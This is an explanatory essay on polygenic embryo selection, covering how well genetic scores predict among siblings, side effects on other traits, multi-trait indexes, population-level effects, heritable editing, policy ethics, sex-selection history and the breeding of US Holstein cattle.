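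Finding no significant harm is weak evidence against a small harm. If a disease affects 1 percent of people, about 215 of the 21,539 chosen siblings would have it, and chance alone could easily make that number 13 percent higher or lower. Under the assumptions of Lencz and colleagues, a typical negative correlation would raise the number by only about 3 percent when the choice is between two siblings, which the test could not have detected. The result does make large side effects on common diseases unlikely, and those are probably what most parents care about.

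Newer scores lose less accuracy within families. Moore, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, developed scores for 17 diseases at Herasight and found no loss of accuracy within families for all except osteoporosis. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025), in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, found a similar result for eight of nine diseases in 18,840 families. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, is a co-author of the second paper. Herasight and Nucleus both profit if parents trust such scores, but their agreement is encouraging because they are rivals and Herasight has publicly attacked Nucleus's earlier work.

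These two papers show that a diabetes score predicts diabetes among siblings, but they provide much less evidence on whether it predicts anything else. Finding out requires testing each score against many other traits, preferably in siblings.

*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) comes closest to doing this for IQ. All of its authors work for Herasight and own a stake in the company. They kept the details of their score secret for commercial reasons, and one of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless those details were disclosed. But they showed that a weaker score built from public data led to similar conclusions.

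In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, b was 0.36, not far below the 0.41 among unrelated people. The test takes only a few minutes and is a noisy measure of intelligence. After correcting for that noise, the researchers estimated b at about 0.45, which would give the best of ten embryos about 7 extra IQ points.

They then looked for side effects on 19 diseases in up to 17,661 sets of siblings. Most of the estimates were favorable, especially for heart disease and related conditions, but only the reduction in high blood pressure was statistically convincing. They found no clear effect on Alzheimer's disease, though the sample had only 461 cases and most participants were still too young for it. In another test, siblings with higher scores reported better health and lower neuroticism but were not noticeably happier.

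### Autism, anorexia and traits without a score

Gusev reports a genetic correlation of 0.30 between education and autism, and 0.17 between education and anorexia. The correlations with IQ are lower, at 0.21 for autism and 0.06 for anorexia. IQ also has a genetic correlation of −0.25 with conscientiousness. These estimates all come from unrelated people, so part of each may reflect family background, which choosing among embryos would not change. The sibling results for smoking and body weight give reason to expect smaller correlations among siblings, but the same may not be true of autism and anorexia.

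Herasight's researchers checked 20 psychological traits in more than 5,000 American children aged nine and ten. Children with higher genetic scores for cognitive ability had fewer symptoms of ADHD, fewer psychotic-like experiences and slightly fewer autistic traits. Across all 20 traits, the score's associations closely matched those of the children's measured intelligence, as one would expect if the score is linked to these traits only through intelligence.

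This is good news for parents worried about autism, but the evidence is incomplete. The study did not compare siblings because there were too few pairs. A questionnaire about autistic traits may also measure something different from what a diagnosis does. Bipolar disorder and anorexia usually begin in the teens or later, so a study of ten-year-olds provides little evidence about them.

It also matters which score parents use for a broad goal like "doing well in life". The paper on income genetics separated out the part of income unrelated to education. This part was associated with a lower risk of some psychiatric disorders for which education raises the risk. Two couples could therefore both select for success but push their children's mental health in opposite directions, if one used a score trained on education and the other used a score trained on income.

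Nobody can check a trait that has no genetic score, and no widely used score exists for a sense of humor or for patience with small children. Researchers also don't know most of the links between variants and traits. Gusev concludes that the extent of pleiotropy for a given trait is "essentially unpredictable".

The formula puts some limit on how bad an unknown side effect can be for one child. For selection among ten embryos to shift an unmeasured trait by half a standard deviation, b would have to be 0.46, which is about as strong as the link between Herasight's score and intelligence, the trait it was built to predict. Someone would probably notice if a score predicted another trait that well. A b of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed but would shift the trait by only 0.05 standard deviations. One family would never see this shift, though it may matter when many parents select on the same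 score.

Parents with little European ancestry get smaller benefits and know less about the side effects. The gain of 0.53 years of schooling for European embryos falls to an estimated 0.35 for East Asian embryos and 0.23 for African ones. According to Herasight figures reported in Astral Codex Ten, choosing among five embryos cuts diabetes risk by 47 percent in a European family and 29 percent in an African one. Weaker prediction also makes the side effects smaller. But researchers have estimated most genetic correlations in Europeans, and nearby variants can differ between populations, so a trade-off measured in one group may not hold in another.

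Newer methods have narrowed but not closed this gap. Herasight's cognitive score keeps about two-thirds of its strength in African American children. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* used British data to show that a score's accuracy can depend on age, sex and social class even among people of the same ancestry.

### Combining many traits in one index

Parents who see 20 separate risks for each of five embryos have a hundred numbers to compare. An index combines these into one number per embryo. It also helps limit known side effects, because a high risk of one disease worsens an embryo's score even when its risk of another is low. Cattle breeders use the same method to balance milk yield against fertility.

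Widen and colleagues define their index as

index = sum over all diseases of (years of life lost to the disease × (average risk − this embryo's risk))

Suppose a disease shortens life by five years and the average risk is 10 percent. An embryo with a 6 percent risk gets a credit of 5 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.2 years for that disease. The estimates of years lost come from published studies of how long patients live.

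An index like this ignores suffering that doesn't kill. Basal cell carcinoma, a common and rarely fatal skin cancer, has no weight in it. An alternative is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which also counts time spent ill. The weight of a disease is then

years of life lost + (disability factor × years lived with the disease)

The disability factor runs from 0 for no loss of quality to 1 for a loss as bad as death. If the disease that shortens life by five years also causes 20 years of illness with a factor of 0.2, its weight rises from 5 to 9. Someone has to decide how bad each illness is, and a parent who has lived with depression may disagree with the official number. The weights are also based on today's medicine, but the embryo may not develop heart disease for another 60 years.

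Widen and colleagues estimate that the highest scorer on their index among ten unrelated people gains about four DALYs. Siblings' scores vary less, which alone would reduce the gain to about 2.8. Herasight says Genomic Prediction's online calculator also relied on data from unrelated people. It showed a 38 percent reduction in diabetes risk, which Herasight calculates should be about 27 percent for siblings.

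Every trait that parents add to an index reduces the gain on the first one, because the embryo that is best overall is often not the best on any single trait. If an index gives equal weight to k uncorrelated scores with the same spread, each trait gets 1/√k of the gain it would get alone. That is 71 percent with two traits and 22 percent with 20, although the total gain across all the traits is larger. For a disease that affects 1 percent of people, selecting among five embryos only on a score that explains 10 percent of liability cuts the risk by about half. With a second trait in the index the reduction is about 40 percent, and with 20 traits it is about 14 percent.

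This loss depends on how the scores are correlated. Two scores with a correlation of 0.22, like those for heart disease and high cholesterol, each keep 78 percent of their gain, but at −0.3 each keeps only 59 percent. Because many diseases tend to occur together, a real index does better than the simple rule implies. In the tests on unrelated people, selecting on the 20-disease index reduced heart disease and type 2 diabetes as much as selecting on the separate scores for those diseases did.

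Parents who want to select for education without raising the risk of bipolar disorder could use an index that leaves the bipolar score unchanged on average. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.28, this would reduce the gain in schooling by only 4 percent. But the index would cancel only the part of the added risk that the bipolar score captures, and that score is still weaker than the one for education. The index also wouldn't protect against changes in traits it doesn't include.

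A company's standard index gives every customer the same weights, which saves parents many difficult decisions. Alexander expects some parents to follow it slavishly and others to second-guess it. *My Family's Embryo Selection Process* describes a couple who set their own weights. Each partner wrote down how much every trait mattered, and they discussed their disagreements and averaged the two lists. In their example, each percentage point of bipolar risk lowers an embryo's score by 120 points, so an embryo with a 0.5 percent risk loses 60. Couples who set their own weights may rank the same embryos differently from the same disease scores.

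## What would change in a population if many parents selected on the same scores?

At today's uptake, almost nothing would change. If half of all parents selected on the same scores, some common diseases would become noticeably rarer and a few other conditions slightly more common, but the population would keep nearly all of its genetic variety. Traits that depend on only a few genes could change much faster. Private choices are most likely to go wrong when a trait's value to a child depends on what other parents choose.

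### Extra cases and prevented cases

HealthDay's *fertility rate decreased 1 percent from 2023 to 2024* (2025) reports 3,628,934 American births in 2024, and ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026) reports that 100,158 of them came from IVF. Suppose all the IVF couples had ten embryos each and picked the one with the highest education score. Each child's risk of bipolar disorder would rise by an estimated 0.16 percentage points. That would add 160 cases (100,158 × 0.0016) over the children's lifetimes to the roughly 36,000 expected anyway among all children born that year. If half of all parents did the same, there would be 2,900 extra cases, a rise of 8 percent. Among the few hundred screened children born so far, the expected number of extra cases is less than one.

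The table does the same for parents who select against a disease:

| What parents select on | What changes | Per 10,000 selected children | If all IVF parents select | If half of all parents select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Bipolar disorder | +16 | +160 | +2,900 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Type 2 diabetes | −550 | −5,500 | −100,000 |
| A disease that affects 1 percent of people | That disease | −50 | −500 | −9,100 |
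| The same rare disease | A negatively correlated disease that affects 20 percent | +70 | +700 | +12,700 |

The diabetes row is for ten embryos and European ancestry. In that case, selection lowers a lifetime risk of 35 percent by about 5.5 percentage points. The reduction is only 2.6 points for African ancestry, so the real American total would be smaller. The last two rows scale up the simulation by Lencz and colleagues, with five embryos and a typical negative correlation of −0.1. The gains in different rows can't be added together, because a couple that picks an embryo for one score has less choice left on the others.

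Selecting on education also has a benefit, estimated at 0.53 extra years of schooling per child. If half of all parents did it, the children born each year would together get almost a million extra years of schooling, or about 330 for every extra case of bipolar disorder. But the benefit could shrink relative to the harm as more parents select. Schooling is partly a positional good, so an extra year may be worth less when everyone else has one too, while each case of bipolar disorder would be just as bad.

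IVF is more common in some places than in the country as a whole. According to USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?*, 6.2 percent of babies in Massachusetts and 7.3 percent in Washington, DC, were conceived through IVF in 2022. But even if all IVF parents in Washington selected on education, the average risk of bipolar disorder among the city's newborns would rise only from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent.

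### Small shifts and rare outcomes

A small shift in the average has the largest proportional effect at the extremes of the distribution, for IQ as for rare diseases. With the older IQ scores, choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 3.6 points. If half of all parents selected this way, the new generation's average would rise by 1.8 points, less than one person's score might vary between two sittings of a test. But the number of children born each year who would score above 130 would rise by 36 percent, from about 83,000 to 112,000, and the number above 145 by 57 percent, from about 4,900 to 7,700.

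By the same arithmetic, 22 percent fewer people would have an IQ below 70. The true reduction would probably be smaller, because many people with very low IQs have a rare mutation or a chromosome problem that the score parents select on doesn't measure.

These figures assume that the parents who select are typical. If those parents were mostly well-educated people whose children would have scored above average anyway, the number of very high scorers would rise more, and the number of very low scorers would hardly fall.

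### What later generations add

Selected children pass on their genes. If half the parents in one generation select and nobody does afterwards, the population's genetic average stays roughly at its new level, provided that selected people have as many children as everyone else. If the next generation selects in the same direction, its shift adds to the first.

Selection on education raises each selected child's position on the hidden liability scale for bipolar disorder by about 0.056 standard deviations. If half of all children were selected this way, the population average would rise by 0.028 standard deviations per generation. The risk of the disorder would rise from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent after five generations and about 2 percent after ten. Ten generations take roughly 300 years, and it is hard to believe that parents would use the same score for that long, or that nobody would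 notice the increase. But the calculation shows that a side effect too small to concern one generation can become serious if people keep making the same choice.

The individual variants would barely change in frequency. Suppose a score consists of m independent variants with equal effects, each with frequency p. If selection moves the score by S standard deviations, then

change in each variant's frequency ≈ S × √(p(1 − p) / 2m)

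For the best of ten embryos, S is 1.09. With 10,000 variants that all start at 50 percent, each favored variant rises to about 50.4 percent among the selected children. With only ten variants, each would rise to about 62 percent. The 10,000 tiny changes add up to a visible change in the trait because they all push it in the same direction.

A common measure of genetic diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ, which is 2p(1 − p). In the example with 10,000 variants, this chance falls from 50 to 49.997 percent. If every couple selected for ten generations, it would still be about 49.7 percent. Embryo selection also lets every couple have their own children, so it doesn't remove whole family lines.

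Selection can change the frequency of a single variant with a large effect much faster. The ε4 version of the gene APOE greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. If one parent carries one copy and the other none, on average half of their embryos will not carry it, and a couple with ten embryos will almost always have at least one without it. If all carriers used IVF and selected against ε4, they could remove most of its copies in one generation.

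### Editing would shift much more

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so parents are no longer limited to the combinations that they happened to produce. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, modeled what would happen if doctors could safely change up to ten variants per disease. They took the variants that large association studies had linked to each disease, assumed that these variants really cause it, and replaced the harmful versions with the protective ones. Their formula is

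risk after editing = 1 − Φ(t + sum of 2pβ over the edited variants)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, t is the liability threshold for the disease, p is the frequency of the harmful variant, and β is its effect on liability. Common harmful variants contribute most, because the average person has more copies of them to replace.

Ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 to 0.2 percent, heart disease from 6 to 0.1 percent and schizophrenia from 1 to 0.1 percent. Depression would fall only from 15 to 9 percent, because it has no known protective variants as strong as those for diabetes. For diabetes, the formula implies that liability falls by about 1.6 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much as it does with selection among ten embryos.

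The effect on a population still depends on how many people have the edits. If half of all children had them, diabetes would affect about 5 percent of the generation instead of 10. Visscher and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of people had edits that lowered their LDL cholesterol by five standard deviations, the population's average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations. In their model, inequality in disease risk rises until half of the population has edited genomes, then falls.

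Widespread editing would also spread mistakes. If the two strongest of the ten heart-disease variants turned out not to cause the disease, the risk would fall by a factor of 9.5 instead of 32. Every edited child would have the same two useless edits, along with any harm these did elsewhere in the body. Genetic effects may also change as the environment changes. If future effects had a correlation of only 0.5 with today's, the ten diabetes edits would reduce the risk to about 1.9 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

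*Heritable polygenic editing* calls critics' fears that popular edits would make people genetically uniform "mostly unfounded". A few dozen edits leave tens of thousands of other variants unchanged. At first, editing can increase variety. If a protective variant has a frequency of 2 percent and half of all children receive two copies, its frequency rises to 51 percent, and two random copies of the gene are then far more likely to differ. This variety disappears only as uptake approaches 100 percent.

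Nobody can do any of this yet. Visscher and colleagues guess that it might become technically possible in about 30 years, and Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* notes that dozens of countries prohibit editing children's genomes. But the technology is improving. D'Agostino reports that in June 2026 researchers at Columbia University edited early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than in earlier experiments, although their method isn't ready for use in reproduction.

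Selection could also become stronger. Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation. About 700 would be enough with the b of 0.45 that Herasight's researchers estimate for intelligence. No couple can produce that many today, but scientists are trying to make eggs from ordinary body cells, a technique that ASRM still describes as experimental.

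### Height, immunity and personality

The gains described so far don't depend on what other parents choose. Some traits have an interdependent payoff, meaning the benefit depends on how many others make the same choice. *Upside Risks*, a 1994 essay by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, discusses the social harms of successful biotechnology. An upside risk comes from a technology that works as intended and that people want to use, so making it safer or more accurate doesn't remove the risk.

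Height is the usual example. Gyngell and Douglas cite research showing that tall people earn more and are more likely to have a long-term partner. These advantages come from being taller than others, so they would cancel out if everyone chose tall children. The costs of larger cars and buildings and of more food and fuel would remain. Peter Singer compares the result to "the peacock's tail", which grew longer because each male had to outdo the others.

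Gyngell and Douglas themselves doubt that the race would go very far. Once they take health and income into account, height is linked to well-being only in men, and very tall people have more heart problems and can find it harder to attract a partner. The effect on average height would also be small. Choosing the embryo with the highest height score out of ten would add an estimated 2.9 centimeters, so the average would rise by about 1.5 centimeters if half of all parents did this. European men grew about 11 centimeters taller between the 1870s and the 1970s, and their societies had little trouble adapting.

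Immunity could be a more serious problem, because parents who all follow the same health statistics can make those statistics wrong. Gyngell and Douglas discuss a gene with one variant that protects against malaria and another that protects against HIV. Suppose half of the population has each variant. HIV infects 5 percent of the people unprotected against it, and malaria infects 3 percent of the people unprotected against it, so 4 percent of the population gets one of the diseases. Suppose also that each disease spreads in proportion to the number of people it can infect.

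A couple that looks at these numbers will choose protection against HIV, because a 3 percent risk of malaria is better than a 5 percent risk of HIV. If every couple does so, twice as many people can catch malaria, and its risk doubles to 6 percent. The average child is then worse off than before anybody selected. The next generation of parents might respond by all switching to the other variant, which would raise the risk of HIV to 10 percent. The best mix in this example is 62.5 percent with protection against HIV and the rest with protection against malaria, for an average risk of 3.75 percent.

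If parents knew what others were choosing and switched gradually, they would settle at that best mix without coercion. But children take decades to grow up, whereas an epidemic can spread in months. Some protective genes may also have drawbacks that nobody has discovered. One variant of the gene CCR5 protects against HIV, but Gyngell and Douglas warn that it might leave people more vulnerable to other infections. This has some support, since Glass and colleagues reported in 2006 that people with two copies of the variant were more likely to become ill from West Nile virus.

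The worry about cognitive traits is that groups may need different kinds of minds. Gyngell and Douglas suggest that parents who want happy children would select against introversion and a tendency to depression, although people with these traits may approach problems in useful ways. Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019), in *Great minds think different*, give the example of Apple, where the introverted engineer Steve Wozniak and the extraverted salesman Steve Jobs each had abilities the other lacked. They also point to a possible trade-off within one person, since people who are bad at ignoring irrelevant details tend to do better on tests of creativity.

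Much of this argument rests on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. Anomaly notes in *Creating Future People* (2024) that the result covers small teams working on particular kinds of problems. It can't be used to work out how many introverts a country needs, and too much diversity can make it harder for people to cooperate.

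The likely loss of diversity is also small. Suppose a score for extraversion has a b of 0.1. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then make a child 0.11 standard deviations more extraverted. If introverts are the least extraverted 15.9 percent of people today, and half of all parents selected against introversion, 14.6 percent of the next generation would still be introverts by the same standard. The share would fall so little because selection on a weak score moves the whole bell curve only slightly and hardly narrows it.

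Depression also raises a moral problem. If depressed people do help others solve problems, they suffer for other people's benefit. Asking parents to accept a higher risk of depression in their child for the sake of society would require much stronger evidence than a few studies of analytical skill.

A compassionate child is good for everyone else but may be easier to exploit, so parents who care only about their own child may select for too little compassion. Intelligence may benefit both the child and others. In response to the worry about competition, Anomaly, who now works for Herasight, argues that people who compete for status often produce better technology, music and jokes along the way. This is plausible for intelligence, but it doesn't address competition over height.

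### Should the state intervene?

Gyngell and Douglas argue that a government could be justified in restricting selection if private choices made everyone worse off. Governments have a reason to protect people's well-being, and parents acting individually in their own child's interests can't solve this kind of problem.

One objection is that parents have a right to choose their children's genes. Gyngell and Douglas reply that a right over one's own body doesn't extend to another person, and that children are not property. Parents do have a right to shape their children through upbringing, but the state limits it, for example by making school compulsory. A right to choose genes would presumably have limits too.

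Gyngell and Douglas conclude that an unlikely harm can justify intervention if it is severe enough, as an epidemic that kills thousands would be. The philosopher John Harris would allow restrictions only for harms that are "real and present, not future and speculative". Taken literally, this would be too strict, because the state is justified in stopping a parent from giving a child a poison that takes effect years later, or one that kills only 1 percent of the children who take it.

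A stranger objection is that selection changes who will exist. Suppose today's choices lead to a deadly epidemic in 200 years. If parents had chosen differently, different people would have met and had different children, and the epidemic's victims would never have been born, so it is hard to say the choices made them worse off. Gyngell and Douglas answer with a case from Derek Parfit, in which a community can live slightly better for a century, but doing so will cause a catastrophe in three hundred years. Most people think the community should avoid the catastrophe, even though its victims would not otherwise exist. Some harms would also come soon enough to affect people already alive.

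People also tend to care less about victims they can't identify. They give generously to rescue trapped miners, but less readily to mine safety, which would save more lives. Gyngell and Douglas doubt that this difference matters morally, and point out that unidentified victims must count for something even if it does.

These replies are convincing, but they only show that intervention could be justified in principle. Gyngell and Douglas admit that there may never be strong enough evidence of a particular harm. Anomaly and colleagues add that regulators can also fail. A regulator would have to know the best mix of personalities for a society, which nobody does, and might favor people like themselves. Anomaly and colleagues would leave parents free to choose unless their choices cause a clear harm with no benefit to make up for it. They also reject the idea that nature should decide, because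 natural selection favors whatever helps genes to spread, whether or not it makes people happy.

For the scores sold today, the numbers are a reason to leave parents free to choose. If every IVF couple were selecting for education, a ban would prevent 160 cases of bipolar disorder a year but take a choice away from a hundred thousand families. The case for a rule is stronger where one gene has a large effect and everyone wants the same version of it.

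### Would parents all want the same thing?

Parents want different traits in their children. If half of them selected for extraversion and the other half for introversion, the population average would stay the same. But almost all parents want a healthy child, so disagreement does little to limit shifts in disease risk.

Selecting on disease scores could also change the sex ratio, even if no parents meant to choose their child's sex. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* describes a concern that embryo screening would favor girls, since many diseases are more common in men. Suppose girls score on average 0.2 standard deviations better than their brothers on a health index. Couples who pick the best of five embryos would have about 79 boys for every 100 girls. If half of all parents did this, the population would have about 91 boys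 for every 100 girls. The 0.2 figure is an assumption, and a company could avoid the problem by comparing each embryo with the average for its own sex.

Most shifts would also be slow and reversible. If half of all American parents began to select tomorrow, only about 5 percent of the population would have been born through selection ten years later. The variants that parents avoided would still be common, so the next generation could select in the opposite direction. Reversal would be harder for a variant like ε4, which could almost disappear, and it would not change people who had already been born.

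### What happened with sex selection

Parents have already made one genetic choice on a large scale. Without selection, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. From the 1980s, ultrasound let parents in much of Asia learn the sex of a fetus cheaply, and many who wanted a son aborted girls. National statistics show how far the ratio moved:

| Country | Boys per 100 girls at or near the peak | More recent figure |
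|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 116.5 (1990) | 105 (2023) |
| China | 121 (2004) | 111 (2020) |
| India | 111 (2011) | 108 (2019–21) |

A small share of parents caused this shift. To raise the ratio from 105 to 116.5 boys per 100 girls, South Koreans had to abort about one in ten of the girls who would otherwise have been born, or about 5 percent of all pregnancies that would otherwise have ended in a birth. Many of these parents already had daughters and wanted a son next. Among third children in the early 1990s, there were about twice as many boys as girls.

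Chao and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world was missing about 23 million female births from 1970 to 2017, nearly all of them in China and India. When the extra boys grew up, many could not find wives. In 2013, Edlund, Li and colleagues compared Chinese provinces and found that crime rose by about 3.4 percent for each 1 percent increase in the ratio of young men to young women. They attributed about a seventh of the rise in crime to the surplus of men.

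Chinese families also began to compete for brides. Wei and Zhang found in 2011 that parents with a son saved more where the sex ratio was higher, apparently to make him a more attractive husband. They estimated that the ratio explained about 60 percent of the increase in household saving between 1990 and 2007. The number of brides stays the same even if every family with a son saves more, and people fear the same kind of race if parents select for height. However, provinces differ in many other ways, and sex ratios were not assigned at random in either study.

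Some girls benefited. Hu and Schlosser found in 2015 that malnutrition among Indian girls fell more in states where sex selection became more common, perhaps because parents were more likely to want the daughters they did have.

South Korea's sex ratio at birth returned to normal by about 2007. In 1987 the government had banned doctors from revealing the sex of a fetus, but the ratio peaked three years later, so the ban alone wasn't enough. Chung and Das Gupta (2007) attribute most of the change to a decline in the wish for sons throughout society. About half of the women surveyed in 1985 said they must have a son, but by 2003 fewer than a fifth did. In 2024 the country's Constitutional Court struck down what remained of the ban.

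Anomaly and colleagues suggest that scarcity can correct an imbalance, since a trait becomes more valuable when it is rare. South Korea offers little support for this. The children born at the peak in 1990 were only about 17 when the sex ratio at birth returned to normal, so most of the bride shortage was still to come. Those men are now in their thirties and still outnumber women of their age.

Sex selection has little effect on a population's overall sex ratio where parents have no strong preference for one sex. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* predicts no change in Australia's ratio, because Australians want sons and daughters equally and most would like a mix. Anomaly and colleagues likewise report no major imbalance from sex selection in Western countries.

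Sex selection therefore shows that parents will use a cheap test in large numbers, even illegally, if they badly want what it offers, and that their choices can harm people who had no part in them. It is a poor guide to the size or speed of changes in polygenic traits. A scan identifies one trait, sex, almost perfectly, so a parent who insists on a son can be nearly certain of getting one, whereas a parent who selects on education can't be nearly certain of the result. If 5 percent of parents selected on education, about the share of South Korean pregnancies that ended in sex selection, the population's risk of bipolar disorder would rise from 1 percent to 1.008 percent.

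## What happened when cattle breeders selected on the same index?

Parents have barely begun to select on genetic scores, but American dairy farmers have chosen bulls by a published score since 1971. Their cows now give far more milk, but for several decades they became harder to get pregnant, until geneticists added fertility to the score. Inbreeding has been harder to control and is still rising.

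### How farmers choose a bull

Most dairy farmers use artificial insemination. They buy frozen semen from a breeding company for about $15 a dose, so one bull can father calves in herds all over the country. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and two million great-granddaughters.

A bull gives no milk, so breeding companies used to wait several years to see how his first daughters performed. They then sold the best bulls widely and used them to father the next generation, as *Genomic Selection Has Changed Dairy Sire Selection* describes. Since January 2009, official evaluations have predicted a calf's merit from its DNA. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years, most inseminations used bulls evaluated only from their DNA.

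Farmers can compare these bulls by an index called net merit. It estimates how much more profit a bull's average daughter will earn over her lifetime than an average cow:

net merit = sum over all traits of (dollar value of one unit × predicted difference in the bull's daughters)

In the US Department of Agriculture's current formula, USDA (2026), a pound of milk fat is worth $5.01. That adds $571 to the index value of a bull whose daughters should give 114 extra pounds of fat a year. Other traits add or subtract similar amounts.

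USDA also publishes versions of the index for farmers who sell milk for cheese or for drinking, or whose cows graze. Among proven Holstein bulls, each version has a correlation of at least 0.97 with the standard index, so farmers with different needs rank the bulls in nearly the same order.

### More milk, fewer pregnancies

Between 1964 and 2004, the average US Holstein's annual milk yield rose by 79 percent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019). By 2004, cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive.

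Feed and housing changed over those years too, but a herd at the University of Minnesota helps separate their effects from genetic ones. Since 1964 the university has kept two lines of Holsteins under the same conditions, one unselected and one selected for milk. The unselected cows' yield and fertility stayed the same, while the selected cows followed the national trend in both. This is strong evidence that selection reduced fertility. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* names how cows are fed around calving as another likely cause of the national decline.

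The genetic correlation between protein yield and fertility is surprisingly weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites an estimate of −0.18 when fertility is measured by daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of nonpregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period. Some other measures of fertility give correlations about twice as strong. Genes also explain only about 4 percent of the differences in pregnancy rate.

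Improving genetic merit for protein by one standard deviation lowers pregnancy rate by 0.18 × √0.04, or 0.036 standard deviations, according to the formula for side effects on a second trait. The same calculation for a perfect education score and bipolar disorder gives 0.125 standard deviations. The effect in cattle became serious because breeders selected in the same direction for generations.

Selection also changed the Holstein genome. Ma and colleagues compared the DNA of unselected and modern Holsteins and found that about 40 percent of the markers they tested had changed in frequency by at least 10 percentage points. One variant, in a gene linked to male infertility, fell from 99 to 39 percent. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, but the regions under selection contained 198 genes with known roles in fertility, and variants there that raise milk yield were especially likely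 to lower pregnancy rate.

### Adding fertility to the index

When a cow didn't conceive, the farmer paid for more semen, more veterinary exams and a badly timed lactation. He bore these costs himself, so he had good reason to avoid bulls with infertile daughters, but he couldn't tell which bulls those were. Cow fertility is only 4 percent heritable, so a farmer can learn very little about a bull from one daughter's record, and a reliable estimate requires records from many daughters. The US had no national evaluation of cow fertility until 2003.

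VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, writes that including fertility in the index might have reduced or prevented the decline. Health traits were not unthinkable before then, since Scandinavian countries already had them in their national indexes. USDA gradually moved weight away from milk:

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Length of productive life | Daughter pregnancy rate | Other traits |
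|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | 0 | 6% |
| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 7% | 27% |
| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| 2025 | 39% | 12% | 3% | 46% |

The other traits now include resistance to six diseases, which together get about 2 percent of the weight, and how much a cow eats.

The 2003 revision barely changed the ranking of bulls. Among recently tested bulls, the new index had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one. But the expected effect on fertility was large. Genetic merit for pregnancy rate had fallen by 1 percentage point during the 1990s, which corresponds to about four extra days before a cow conceives. VanRaden calculated that selecting on the new index would raise genetic merit for pregnancy rate by 1 point over the next decade, while slightly slowing progress in yield.

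The trend later reversed, and García-Ruiz and colleagues reported in 2016 that fertility, lifespan and udder health were all improving genetically, helped by DNA testing. USDA has since cut the index's weight on daughter pregnancy rate, partly because it now estimates that delayed pregnancy costs less. It expects the current index to lower daughter pregnancy rate by 0.2 points per decade but to raise the share of inseminations that succeed by more than 2 points.

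### A lethal mutation in a popular bull

Chief carried a damaged copy of APAF1, a gene that embryos need to develop normally. Cattle with one damaged copy are healthy, but embryos with two die, mostly between days 60 and 200 of pregnancy. Farmers who mated Chief to unrelated cows therefore noticed nothing. The losses began once his descendants were so common that farmers were mating them with one another.

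If a share q of cattle carries the mutation, each parent passes it on with probability q/2, so under random mating

share of pregnancies lost = (q/2)²

In the 1980s and 1990s, more than 8 percent of US Holsteins carried the mutation, which implies that it ended about one pregnancy in 625. With half as many carriers, it would have ended one in 2,500. So the risk of using one of Chief's descendants depended on how many other farmers had done the same.

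The geneticists who identified the mutation estimated that it had caused 525,000 miscarriages worldwide over 35 years. At $800 each, the loss comes to $420 million. They valued the extra milk from Chief's genes at $30 billion, about 70 times as much. That figure overstates what farmers gained, because it leaves out the cost of feed and compares Chief with an average bull, when farmers would probably have used the next-best bull without him. Subtracting 39 percent for feed, the share USDA now assumes, would still leave $18 billion.

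The extra milk came from Chief's other genes, so breeders could have had it without the lost pregnancies if they had known about the mutation. In 2011, researchers with DNA from tens of thousands of Holsteins noticed that none had two copies of one stretch of Chief's chromosome 5. A later test of 246,773 cattle found 5,299 carriers of the mutation but no animal with two damaged copies, although about 28 would be expected if such embryos survived. By 2015 only 2 percent of Holsteins were carriers. Breeders can now use Chief's descendants without mating two carriers.

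### Inbreeding since DNA testing

An animal's inbreeding coefficient is the probability that its two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. The average for US Holstein cows was 4.6 percent in 2000, 5.6 percent in 2009 and 6.6 percent in 2015, according to VanRaden's *Genomic Tools to Improve Progress and Preserve Variation for Future Generations*. *Inbreeding*, an episode of the University of Minnesota podcast The Moos Room, gives 10.9 percent for 2025.

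The 2025 figure may come from a different method, so the recent rise could be smaller than it looks. But DNA measurements also show a rapid increase. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that one DNA-based measure of inbreeding in North American Holsteins rose from 12 percent in 2011 to 15 percent in 2016. In Italian Holsteins, genetic diversity has fallen about eight times as fast since 2010 as in the two decades before.

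Effective population size measures how quickly a population loses genetic variety. It is the number of animals in an idealized, randomly mating population that would become inbred at the same rate. A population with an effective size of N loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its variety each generation.

*Information provision and network externalities* (Funes-Leal and Hutchins, 2023) puts the effective size of the US bull population at 43 to 66. *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis of four geographically distinct Holstein cattle* cites a range of 49 to 127 for Holsteins in several countries. The US has about eight million Holstein cows, but at an effective size of 50, they lose 1 percent of their genetic variety per generation, the same rate as an ideal herd of 50 animals.

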